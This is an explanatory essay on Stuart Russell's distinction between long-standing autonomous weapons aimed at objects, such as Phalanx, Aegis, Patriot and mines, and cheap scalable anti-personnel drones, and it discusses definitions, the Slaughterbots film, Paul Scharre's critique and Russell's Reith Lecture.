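# Stuart Russell's distinction between existing autonomous weapons and scalable anti-personnel ones

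## The weapons said to exist already, and the argument built on them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict such weapons, mostly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Opponents of a ban often reply that armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, including mines and the guns and missiles that defend ships. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading textbook on artificial intelligence, agrees that autonomous weapons already exist but says that most of the old ones fire at objects. He puts cheap machines that find and kill people in a different class, since an attacker could launch them in any number and they would be weapons of mass destruction.

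### What makes a weapon autonomous

Russell spoke as an invited expert at the 2015 CCW meeting, partly to clarify the word "autonomy". *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. The programmers do not choose the program's moves. Once someone starts a game, it soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and the program calculates from that position which piece to move and which enemy piece to take. An autonomous weapon similarly attacks based on information that the operator did not have when launching it, but it gets that information from a camera or radar instead of a board.

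None of this requires consciousness, malice or machine learning. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell argued that it hardly matters whether engineers build the system with neural networks or hand-written rules.

The US Defense Department adopted nearly the same definition in 2012. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out the distinctions that came with it. A "human-supervised" autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has already selected. A human-piloted drone such as the American Reaper is not autonomous, because a remote operator chooses its targets. Horowitz imagines an outwardly identical Reaper with software that lets it fly off, find a particular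 person and launch its missiles. That would be an autonomous weapon, and in 2016 no military appeared to be planning one.

### Ship guns, missile batteries and mines

Phalanx is the usual example of an autonomous weapon already in service. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that protects a warship from missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) dates the gun's first installation to 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. The gun responds to radar contacts that look like anti-ship missiles or fast aircraft. It can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a target on its own, then check whether the target has been destroyed. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which lasts about twenty seconds.

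According to Horowitz, the operator of a gun of this type ordinarily identifies the incoming missiles or planes and fires at them. If there are too many to handle, the operator turns on an automatic mode, and keeps a switch that stops it. A version of Phalanx dating from 1999 can also fire at helicopters and small fast boats. Those have people in them, so a gun called "anti-materiel" because its sensors look for objects may still kill people.

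Aegis is a larger combat system that ties together a warship's radars, computers and missiles. It entered service in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga and works against aircraft, ships, submarines and ballistic missiles. In Watermolen's (2025) account in the US Navy article *The shield of the fleet*, radar detects a threat, computers merge the data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates the timing and point of interception. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on warships, Aegis can also act on its own against targets that look threatening, leaving the operator only a veto.

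Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, does a similar job on land. The Army has used it since the early 1980s, at first against aircraft and, since the 1991 Gulf War, mainly against ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can run the battery in manual or automatic mode.

Mines are much older and simpler. An anti-vehicle mine is set off by a vehicle's weight or magnetic field, and an anti-personnel mine by a footstep or a tug on a tripwire. Once soldiers have laid a mine, no person has any further part in what it does. Armies have used such explosives for centuries, and anti-vehicle mines arrived with the tank in the First World War. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts both kinds as autonomous weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism who appeared with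 Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast, called mines a very simple form of autonomy but said that militaries explicitly leave them out of the discussion.

The anti-personnel mine on this list is a problem for anyone who says that the old autonomous weapons don't target people, because people are its only targets. One can quibble about whether a mine "selects" a target, since it can't go looking for one.

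### Deaths from weapons aimed at objects

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 civilians. An unsigned online catalogue, Artificial Weapons' *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, classifies this as "autonomous weapon misidentification". *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, a primer by Mike Sexton and Erik Carneal from the American think tank Third Way, calls the system "human-supervised" and draws the opposite lesson, that human review guarantees nothing.

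Their description is better. The ship's captain authorised the missiles, but automation contributed to the mistake through the display. The Aegis article at Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopaedia, cites analyses that faulted the user interface. Aegis reassigns its contacts' tracking numbers as more data comes in, so a captain who asks about a contact by its old number can get an answer about a different aircraft.

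The Patriot cases are less clear. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American units fired Patriots in eleven engagements. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two brought down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White.

The Tornado was returning to base on 23 March when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery then engaged it under self-defence rules, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, which finds no single cause. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew fired on the computer's recommendation, thinking a missile was heading for their outpost. A person also seems to have approved firing on the F/A-18.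 The AI Incident Database, which lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under that incident, titles it a misclassification that killed the pilot "upon approval to fire".

Both Patriot crews were present, but they gave their approval in seconds, to a classification they had little means of checking. That is weak human control, and the Pentagon's own reviewers thought so. SpaceNews reported the summary of a study by the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel, which concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had more say in choosing targets. The study also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Government Executive obtained an Army briefing from the year of the accidents that had already recommended running the batteries manually (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly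 fire problems*, 2003). The introduction to a study of Patriot by John Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist, attributes the accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Of all the deaths from object-directed systems in this section, the three in the Patriot accidents come closest to being caused by an autonomous weapon.

### Weapons that look for people

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean .50 calibre sentry gun that can recognise people and aim at them. Popular Science (2016) treated it as proof that autonomous killing machines already existed. The gun is set up to request a human operator's permission before it shoots, but the magazine described this as "more a courtesy than a requirement". If that is right, the owner can change this setting. Kallenborn cites another South Korean gun, the SGR-A1, as having the same capability, and believes that it is stationed on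 the border with North Korea. Both guns are stationary turrets, so they can only shoot people who come within range.

The Kargu-2 is a multicopter drone about the size of a dinner plate, made by the Turkish company STM, which revealed the first Kargu in 2017. Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that it flies at 90 miles an hour and carries a 3-pound explosive charge, enough to destroy a vehicle or kill people. In 2021, he summarised STM's advertising as offering autonomous hits, face recognition and the tracking of human targets.

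A 2021 report by a UN panel of experts was followed by a headline about a first killing by a robot, but it is poor evidence for that claim. The report said that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell's essay puts the word "autonomously" in front of that quotation. The panel did class the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, and described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But the quoted sentence also covers ordinary combat drones, and the panel did not say that any Kargu-2 was running in autonomous mode during those attacks or record a death from one. The report is good evidence only that the drone was in Libya and that the panel thought it capable of autonomous attack.

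Turkey denies that the drone even had the capability. Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that the Turkish ambassador had used a prepared statement at that May's CCW meeting to accuse the international community of slander. The ambassador said that the drone had never been autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was. Russell had kept copies of the original adverts from an internet archive, and they clearly promoted autonomous hits on human targets. The adverts refute the claim that nobody had called the drone autonomous, but they don't establish what it could do, since arms makers exaggerate.

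Newer reports come from Ukraine. In June 2026, a senior figure in the country's defence industry said that ten AI-controlled drones with no link to an operator had killed a couple of Russian soldiers two years earlier. In August 2026, there was an allegation that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainians. Neither account has been proven yet.

### Too late to ban, or too useful

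Opponents of a ban draw two conclusions from this record. One is that it is too late to ban something that has been in use for so long. Sexton and Carneal supply the premise that lethal autonomous weapons "predate the computer era", adding that many of those in service are decades old and that even a mine is one. But they don't conclude that rules are hopeless, and they think limits on certain classes, such as turrets, are realistic. Long use alone doesn't make a ban impossible, since most states gave up anti-personnel mines by treaty after generations of use.

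The other conclusion, that any definition wide enough to matter would outlaw missile defence, is much harder to answer. Sexton and Carneal object that a treaty requirement for a person to fire every autonomous weapon "will simply not work" for Phalanx. Horowitz shows that under a loose definition, which counts a homing munition as selecting and engaging its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

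The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, supports a ban but accepts in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that defensive systems must detect, evaluate and respond within seconds. Sharkey excludes Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome from the "fully autonomous" category because they are local and defensive, do not target humans, and need a person to switch them on in an emergency, but admits that the distinction is a fine one. The missile-defence argument therefore defeats a ban on everything that meets the Pentagon's definition, but not a ban on a narrower class, if someone can define that class. Russell proposes to define it by who the target is and whether the harm grows with the number of weapons.

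### "Do not yet exist"

Other governments have resisted a ban on the opposite ground. In 2016 AI researchers wrote to the British government asking it to consider a ban. In the reply that Russell read to the House of Lords committee, Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, said that fully autonomous systems "do not yet exist" and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". STM revealed the Kargu a year later. That same year, by Russell's account, the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily called the subject science fiction and said that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

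Britain defined "autonomous" differently, so Fallon's statement was not simply false. Russell told the committee that Britain reserved the word for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent". It called a weapon that follows an identifiable set of rules merely "automated", however little its operator had to do with choosing the target. By that definition Phalanx is automated, and so probably is every other weapon described above. Russell complained that no weapon met Britain's definition, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up, and nobody could base a useful ban on such a definition. The same disagreement had arisen at the 2015 UN talks. According to CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), some participants held that existing systems qualified as autonomous, while Britain said that autonomous weapons "do not and may never"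 exist.

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries in the CCW's expert group agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and analyses the wording, which covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator stepping in. The group's chair added, in a United Nations transcript, that a system still meets the definition when people set only the class of target and the machine picks the individual one. Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed in 1980, can shoot down a crewed aircraft when set to automatic, so it appears to qualify, and under this definition the claim that such weapons don't exist is wrong. Yet as recently as March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense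 Primer* (2026), written for American legislators, described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

Russell said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that "there is no right definition" of an autonomous weapon. Every wording includes some weapons and excludes others, he argued, and debating it delays the question of what to do about the dangerous ones. Kallenborn partly agreed, but thought negotiators still needed a common wording, because someone who counts vehicles as targets will see different risks from someone who counts only people.

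## Russell's two tests: who is targeted, and whether harm grows with numbers

Russell sorts autonomous weapons by whether they attack people and whether an attacker can do more harm simply by launching more of them. He worries most about weapons that meet both criteria. He gave his reasons piecemeal in essays, interviews and testimony between 2015 and 2023, and they are not always consistent.

### The target

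In a 2015 commentary in Nature, Russell wrote that autonomous weapons become lethal when their targets include humans. In 2022, in Issues in Science and Technology, he called missile defences "autonomous but not lethal" because they fire at missiles. His definition depends on a weapon's intended targets, so it excludes these systems even though Phalanx rounds would kill anyone they hit and Patriot missiles killed three airmen in 2003.

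Later in 2015 Russell signed an open letter that made a different distinction. Its signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (text reproduced by Stop Killer Robots, 2015). One of the letter's organisers repeated the word "offensive" soon afterwards in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, a reply in The Conversation to a philosopher who opposed the ban.

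The two lines give the same result for the signatories' own example, an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description, but different results for other weapons. A South Korean sentry gun shoots at people, but a ban on offensive weapons would not cover it because it is defensive. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects an air-defence radar and then dives into it, so it is offensive, but it targets an object rather than people.

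Russell's line is easier to apply than one between defensive and offensive weapons, because whether a weapon is defensive depends on where its owner puts it and who started the war. The Pentagon already had a rule like Russell's in its 2012 directive, which Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, described as prohibiting the autonomous selection of human targets "even in defensive settings". Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reads the policy as prohibiting this only when there is no appropriate human control.

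Russell hasn't always kept to his own test. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he said that the Harpy seemed to meet all the criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon, though by his own description it looks for radars or tanks. Radars and tanks usually have crews, but if that made the Harpy lethal, Phalanx would be lethal too, since it can fire at helicopters and small boats, and Russell would lose the category he needs for missile defence. The test works only if "target" means whatever the weapon's sensors look for, which makes the Harpy an anti-materiel weapon even though it may kill people.

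### Numbers without operators

An autonomous weapon by definition needs nobody to supervise each attack, so the number of weapons one person can launch depends on money rather than manpower. On the podcast, Russell called scalability "a logical consequence of autonomy".

Russell had explained in 2016 that a system is scalable if its owner can increase its impact just by having lots more of it. His first example, the growth of nuclear bombs from tons to megatons, was odd because it involves bigger bombs, not more of them. His comparison with Kalashnikov rifles is clearer. A million rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting that many soldiers takes more or less a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them.

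The signatories of the 2015 letter also warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", meaning cheap, common and available on the black market. The combined claim is that these weapons would spread as rifles have, but without each needing a soldier to operate it.

In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell compared killing with scalable autonomous weapons to the way Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees. Google's software repeats the same step a billion times in a loop, and the company buys more hardware if it needs it.

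Russell's argument doesn't depend on the machines making mistakes. The roboticist Ron Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by being more careful than soldiers. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use the weapons only when, and against the same people as, they now use soldiers. He compares this to assuming that cruise missiles would only ever replace spears. He has come to think that both sides have spent too much effort on targeting accuracy. Even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would let its owner kill as many intended targets as he could afford.

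Russell concedes that autonomy has little point in small numbers. He told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, because they are more effective for now. Only someone who wants tens of thousands of drones has to do without pilots. On the podcast, Kallenborn gave a reason to doubt this. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous drone doesn't need that link. If he is right, armies will make even small numbers of drones autonomous to get around jamming, and will then have weapons that scale whether or not they wanted them.

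How many weapons the money would buy is mostly guesswork. Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that a small group could launch them in the tens of thousands, "or conceivably even in the millions". He imagined that each might cost as little as a landmine, which he priced at about £6. This looks far too low, since a landmine has no motors, camera or computer, but the argument holds even if the real price is much higher. A new American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million, according to the figure Russell gave Breaking Defense, a defence news site. If a drone cost a hundred times as much as Russell's landmine, the price of one tank would still buy roughly ten thousand drones.

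His forecast of how far they would spread is also a guess. He told the Lords to expect proliferation on the scale of the AK-47, with about 100 million in non-government hands; on the podcast two years earlier, he had said 75 million. Russell accepts that spread on this scale would require factories, and told the committee he doubted that the Islamic State could have set up a plant making millions of such weapons. The terrorists in his argument would therefore have to buy the weapons after some state or company had mass-produced them.

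The same reasoning explains why he worries less about tanks and submarines. He sees robot tanks as weapons for wars between major powers, and told Breaking Defense that he wasn't too concerned about swarms of them because there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city". Removing the crew makes a tank smaller and cheaper, but not by enough for anyone to stockpile vast numbers in secret. He sets submarines apart because there are few civilians underwater. He told the Lords that autonomous submarines still raise questions of cybersecurity and accidental escalation, but that nobody will use one as a weapon of mass destruction.

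Russell uses this argument to appeal to governments' self-interest, and his precedent is biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. Cheap weapons of that power help the weak against the strong, so the United States stood to lose by developing them. Richard Nixon became convinced of this and renounced them in 1969. Russell thinks the major powers are in the same position with autonomous weapons.

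The parallel works well for cost but poorly for usefulness. Kallenborn pointed out on the podcast that militaries gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they couldn't control them, since a change in the wind might carry the agent back to their own side. But the drones Russell describes would attack the people their owner chose. He told the Lords that they would be "very much more useful than nuclear weapons", and governments are slower to renounce useful weapons.

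### Ten times as many

Suppose a navy has a hundred Phalanx guns and buys nine hundred more. Each gun needs a ship to carry it and sailors to maintain it and switch it on. The people at risk are those in aircraft and boats that come within range, and adding guns doesn't bring more of them into range. If the enemy sends five aircraft, a thousand guns have the same five targets as a hundred would.

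A hundred human-piloted drones, each able to attack one person, need a hundred pilots, and a thousand drones need a thousand. The number of people who have to take part therefore grows as fast as the number at risk. Russell had heard that a big military drone could require up to 15 people, in which case a thousand of them would need 15,000.

Suppose that a team of five launches a hundred autonomous anti-personnel drones. If another 900 are ready to fly, the same five people can launch a thousand. The number of people at risk again rises from a hundred to a thousand. With piloted drones, the number at risk per pilot stayed at one, but here the number per team member rises from 20 to 200.

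Real systems can fall between these cases. An operator who only has to approve each attack, and takes ten seconds to do so, can approve 360 in an hour. This is a limited form of human control, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had little more. Kallenborn expects even this to become difficult as a swarm grows, because the operator would have more sensors to follow. He also thinks a separate operator for each attack drone would be infeasible in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. So the limit on harm depends on how much of a person's attention each attack takes, which can be very little even when a person approves every attack.

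### The older weapons again

Most of the weapons that opponents of a ban point to fall outside Russell's class on at least one count.

| Weapon | Does it look for people? | Does harm grow with numbers alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot | No, though people may be inside the target | No: each needs a crew and fires only at what comes within range |
| Harpy | No, it looks for radars | Partly: no operator per attack, but an enemy has only so many radars |
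| Sentry guns | Yes | No: each covers one patch of ground |
| Human-piloted drones | The pilot does | No: each needs a pilot |
| Anti-vehicle mines | No, though vehicles carry people | Partly: no operator, but they wait for a vehicle |
| Anti-personnel mines | They react to people | Partly: no operator, but they wait for a victim |
| Kargu-2, as its maker advertised it | Yes | Yes, if someone builds enough of them |

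Anti-personnel mines are the hardest case. They are cheap, work unattended, and target only people. Armies can lay them in enormous numbers, and aircraft can scatter them, so labour isn't much of a limit. On a strict reading, both of Russell's tests put them in the same class as killer drones.

Even a million mines stay where they are and endanger only the people who cross that ground, unlike searching drones, which endanger whoever their owner sends them to find. Neither of Russell's tests includes movement. His usual definition partly captures the difference, since it covers weapons that can "locate, select and engage human targets", and a mine doesn't locate anyone.

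Kallenborn adds mobility, a condition missing from Russell's tests. He counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is both "self-targeting" and "self-mobile", and the South Korean gun is only self-targeting. He writes that a self-targeting gun on the Antarctic sea ice threatens hardly anyone, but with wheels it could wander into a research station. Russell would do well to adopt this condition, because without it an opponent can answer that the world has lived with scalable anti-personnel weapons for generations.

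### Support troops and shells

One objection to the claim that a few people could use a million weapons is that armies need far more people in support roles than in combat. Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a critique of one of Russell's lectures, reproduces US Army figures that put combat troops at 28% of the force in 1918, about 7% in Vietnam in 1968 and 11% in Iraq in 2005. People would also have to build, store, charge and transport a million drones.

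But many of those support troops looked after other soldiers, and drones need no food or field hospitals. Scott argued that armies are more likely to use AI for supply than for swarms of killer drones, and automated supply would cut the support force further. Even so, the objection corrects Russell's account, because a very large attack would require an organisation with a factory, and "a few people" would be enough only for the last step.

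Artillery is a better counterexample, because a gun crew can do more harm by firing more shells. A cluster munition scatters many small bombs without anyone choosing where each one lands. The air raid on Tokyo in March 1945 used ordinary incendiaries and killed about as many people as the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Weapons whose harm can grow faster than the number of operators are therefore not new.

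But the raid on Tokyo took an air force, and artillery has to come within range, so mostly only states and well-equipped armies can use either. Shells and bombs also hit whoever is underneath. Russell's case therefore depends on the target test and the low price of scalable autonomous weapons, as well as the scale test.

### Whether "mass destruction" fits

In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell treats it as obvious that anything that lets one person kill a million others by typing a command is a weapon of mass destruction. But the term has an official definition, which a UN commission adopted in 1948. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes this definition, which covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect".

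A swarm would have to be very large to match an atomic bomb. Kallenborn puts the dead at Hiroshima between 90,000 and 146,000, so a million drones would kill about as many people if about one in ten killed somebody. On the podcast, Kallenborn agreed that a million drones might do that much harm, but not as much as the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Russell accepted this at the time. Two years later, Russell told the Lords that swarms would have "the same lethal effect as a hydrogen bomb", which overstates how lethal they would be.

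No one has used a swarm of anywhere near that size either. An article published by NDU Press (2022), the US National Defense University's publisher, said that nobody had yet used a true swarm of small drones against an adversary. The unproven reports from Ukraine since then concern one drone and a group of ten.

Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, ranks drone swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological ones and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones. As a rule of thumb, he counts a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction if it has at least 1,000 armed drones, though he admits that the number is arbitrary.

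Kallenborn also thinks the UN wording is too loose, because an assassin can use a biological toxin to kill one person, and almost any weapon is "comparable" to that. In his longer study for the US Air Force, he instead looks at why governments have treated weapons of mass destruction as special, and finds three reasons: the degree of harm, moral objections, and unusual ways of killing such as disease or radiation. A large enough swarm can pass any threshold of harm, but it has no unusual way of killing because it carries ordinary arms. He objects morally only to armed swarms that choose their own targets, because they can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

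That is qualified support for Russell, who commented on the study before publication. Others are divided over whether to call swarms weapons of mass destruction. The media scholar Weber accepts the label in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), while the NDU article presents it as one expert's theory. The label would have legal consequences, because two treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from space without defining them, and both would then cover swarms. Russell suspects that such consequences explain some of the resistance he has met.

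Kallenborn and Russell both call these swarms weapons of mass destruction, but for opposite reasons. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn called them "inherently" unable to distinguish military from civilian targets. Russell stresses how selective they would be. He told the Lords that their owner could pick victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would leave no radioactive wasteland behind. A critic might say that a weapon that kills only chosen people and spares the city is the opposite of a weapon of mass destruction.

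A weapon that spares the city can still meet the UN definition, which names chemical and biological weapons even though they also leave buildings standing. A weapon that can pick out a group can also still kill civilians. It might recognise men of a certain age by their appearance but be unable to distinguish which of them are soldiers, or which are surrendering. Russell and Kallenborn can therefore both be right about the same weapon. If recognition improves, Kallenborn's moral objection weakens, as he acknowledges, but the selective massacre that Russell fears becomes easier.

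Russell stretches the term further when he argues on the podcast that a swarm could hold a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and threatening the rest. Holding a city this way would be closer to occupying it than to destroying it.

Russell says these weapons let a war grow smoothly from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with no obvious threshold on the way. This also makes the label "weapon of mass destruction" harder to apply, because it seems to describe the number of drones used and not the kind of weapon. Kallenborn answers that almost all traditional weapons of mass destruction also come in trivial sizes, and that a vial of nerve agent is a chemical weapon however little it holds.

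## The Slaughterbots film, the Reith Lecture and the critics

Most people encountered Russell's argument about numbers through *Slaughterbots*, a short film that he and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. It opens with the head of an invented arms company showing an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge, which he demonstrates on a mannequin. He declares nuclear weapons obsolete and says that a $25 million order of the drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end and warns that engineers would only have to combine and shrink existing technologies to build such weapons.

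Russell told Crowder that the idea came from a meeting with a very senior Defense Department official. The official assured his visitors, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons were not going to take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer network in the Terminator films. The visitors were worried instead that an attacker could launch as many of these weapons as he liked, and Russell decided that a video would make this clear. He wrote a one-page outline, little of which survived. The production company came up with the sales presentation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, paid for the film. All the drones are computer-generated.

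Russell first showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva, according to a press interview reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Reith Lectures*. The film had more than two million views online within six weeks.

The drone in the film meets both of Russell's tests, since it hunts people and needs no pilot. But the film shows only selective killings, and the destruction of half a city comes up only in the sales pitch. The Future of Life Institute's campaign website has since blurred Russell's distinction further by using "slaughterbots" as another name for autonomous weapons in general, which, taken literally, would include Phalanx.

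### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), he called the film "very much science fiction" and said it was excellent propaganda but failed miserably as an argument for a ban.

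Scharre accepted that the technology exists. He objected to four assumptions that he found in the film, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence exists;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

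He thought that these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. In his rejoinder the next month, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre thanked them for a thorough, point-by-point answer and said the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible. He wrote that their differences had as much to do with politics and how institutions react to technology.

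Scharre's wording combines two claims, that governments will mass-produce these drones and that they will do so in order to commit mass killings. Russell's argument depends only on the first. He told Crowder that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically", whatever the buyer intended. An army might buy a hundred thousand of them to fight enemy infantry, and whoever controlled that stock could send it against a city. Scharre's objection holds against the film's salesman, who advertises the drones for mass killing, but it does little to weaken Russell's own argument. Russell told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that without a ban, manufacturers would produce autonomous weapons in very large numbers, as they did mines before the landmine treaty, and that buyers would find them on the international arms market.

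Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against small drones a "farce". He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net them, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, heavier drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones through. Scharre proposed more layers of defence against this.

Earlier that month, Crowder had asked Russell whether he agreed with the salesman that nothing could stop the drones. "Well, of course, he would say that," Russell replied, but he knew of no effective countermeasure either. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he doubted it would work against a very large swarm. He accepted that defenders might send up their own swarms, but said they would need to have them waiting almost everywhere someone might attack.

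That last point is his best one. Chicken wire over a window doesn't protect a crowd in the street, and a government can't put a net over every city, even if it can defend its bases. Jamming, which Scharre lists, also works less well against autonomous drones. But Scharre is right that "no effective defence" is too strong, because a defence that stopped half the drones would double the number an attacker needed.

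Scharre and Russell are closer on keeping these weapons from terrorists than the list of assumptions suggests. Scharre wrote that nothing could keep the underlying technology away from terrorists, who could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons much as they already drive cars into crowds, but he denied that they would get the military-grade version. Russell likewise told the Lords committee that the software would inevitably spread, and that the question was whether such groups could get the machines in large enough numbers. He made the same point to Crowder about chemical weapons. Anyone can find the recipes online, he said, but nobody has mass-produced the weapons since the treaty banning them, and he thought that this had made a huge difference.

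So both men expect terrorists to have a few crude weapons, but they disagree about whether large numbers of good ones would leak out of arsenals and factories. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a warning about a different source, civilian drones bought and converted in bulk, and a proposal that manufacturers vet their customers. Russell expects such conversions to stay small in scale. Governments also arm such groups on purpose, as Iran has armed the Houthis in Yemen, and better security at arsenals would not prevent this.

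Some modest coordinated attacks had already taken place by early 2018. Scharre mentioned thirteen homemade drones that attacked a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats that attacked a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. Breaking Defense later added the Islamic State's use of small drones as flying bombs and an attempt to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. Scharre predicted that non-state groups would launch larger attacks, using drones that were more autonomous and would eventually coordinate with one another, but he thought these attacks were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction".

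This record fits Russell's concession that autonomy adds little when weapons are used in small numbers. Kallenborn's threshold of 1,000 armed drones is nearly eighty times the number that attacked the air base. Even if it needed no pilots, a terrorist group would still have to buy 1,000 drones, hide them and get them within range.

The exchange paid less attention to the danger that governments might use these weapons on their own people, which doesn't depend on weapons leaking from an arsenal or on capable terrorists. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), Scharre called this a "very, very valid" concern. Security forces sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, as some did when the Eastern Bloc collapsed, and he said that autonomous weapons could remove that check on a dictator. A state already has the factories, the warehouses and the lists of names.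 It could also frighten a population into obedience without killing as many people as an atomic bomb would, so this reason for Russell's worry holds even if "weapon of mass destruction" is the wrong label.

### The Reith Lecture

Russell put his case to a much wider public in 2021, when he gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, on living with artificial intelligence. He recorded the second lecture, on warfare, in Manchester on 3 November, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 8 December.

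World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* gives a short summary of the lecture. Russell discussed drone swarms, self-driving tanks and submarines, but was mainly concerned with lethal autonomous weapons. He repeated his warning that they would become cheap and available to everyone, and argued that this makes wars more likely to start and to escalate. He was optimistic about a ban and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. He also recalled that a Turkish company had produced such a weapon, presumably the unproven Kargu, three weeks after Russian commentators dismissed the idea.

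According to the summary, Russell said the entire AI industry opposes such weapons. That can't be literally true, since some companies make them. He was more careful about defence research in general. In the lecture, as he reminded the Lords committee two years later, he said that if your taxes pay someone to die in your defence, refusing to help protect them is hardly a moral position.

Scott, of De Montfort University, complained in 2022 that the BBC had advertised a lecture on the future role of AI in warfare but broadcast one on why lethal autonomous weapons are bad. Russell had campaigned against these weapons for years and had no military background, yet the format made him the voice of authority. Scott timed the programme and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 74% of it.

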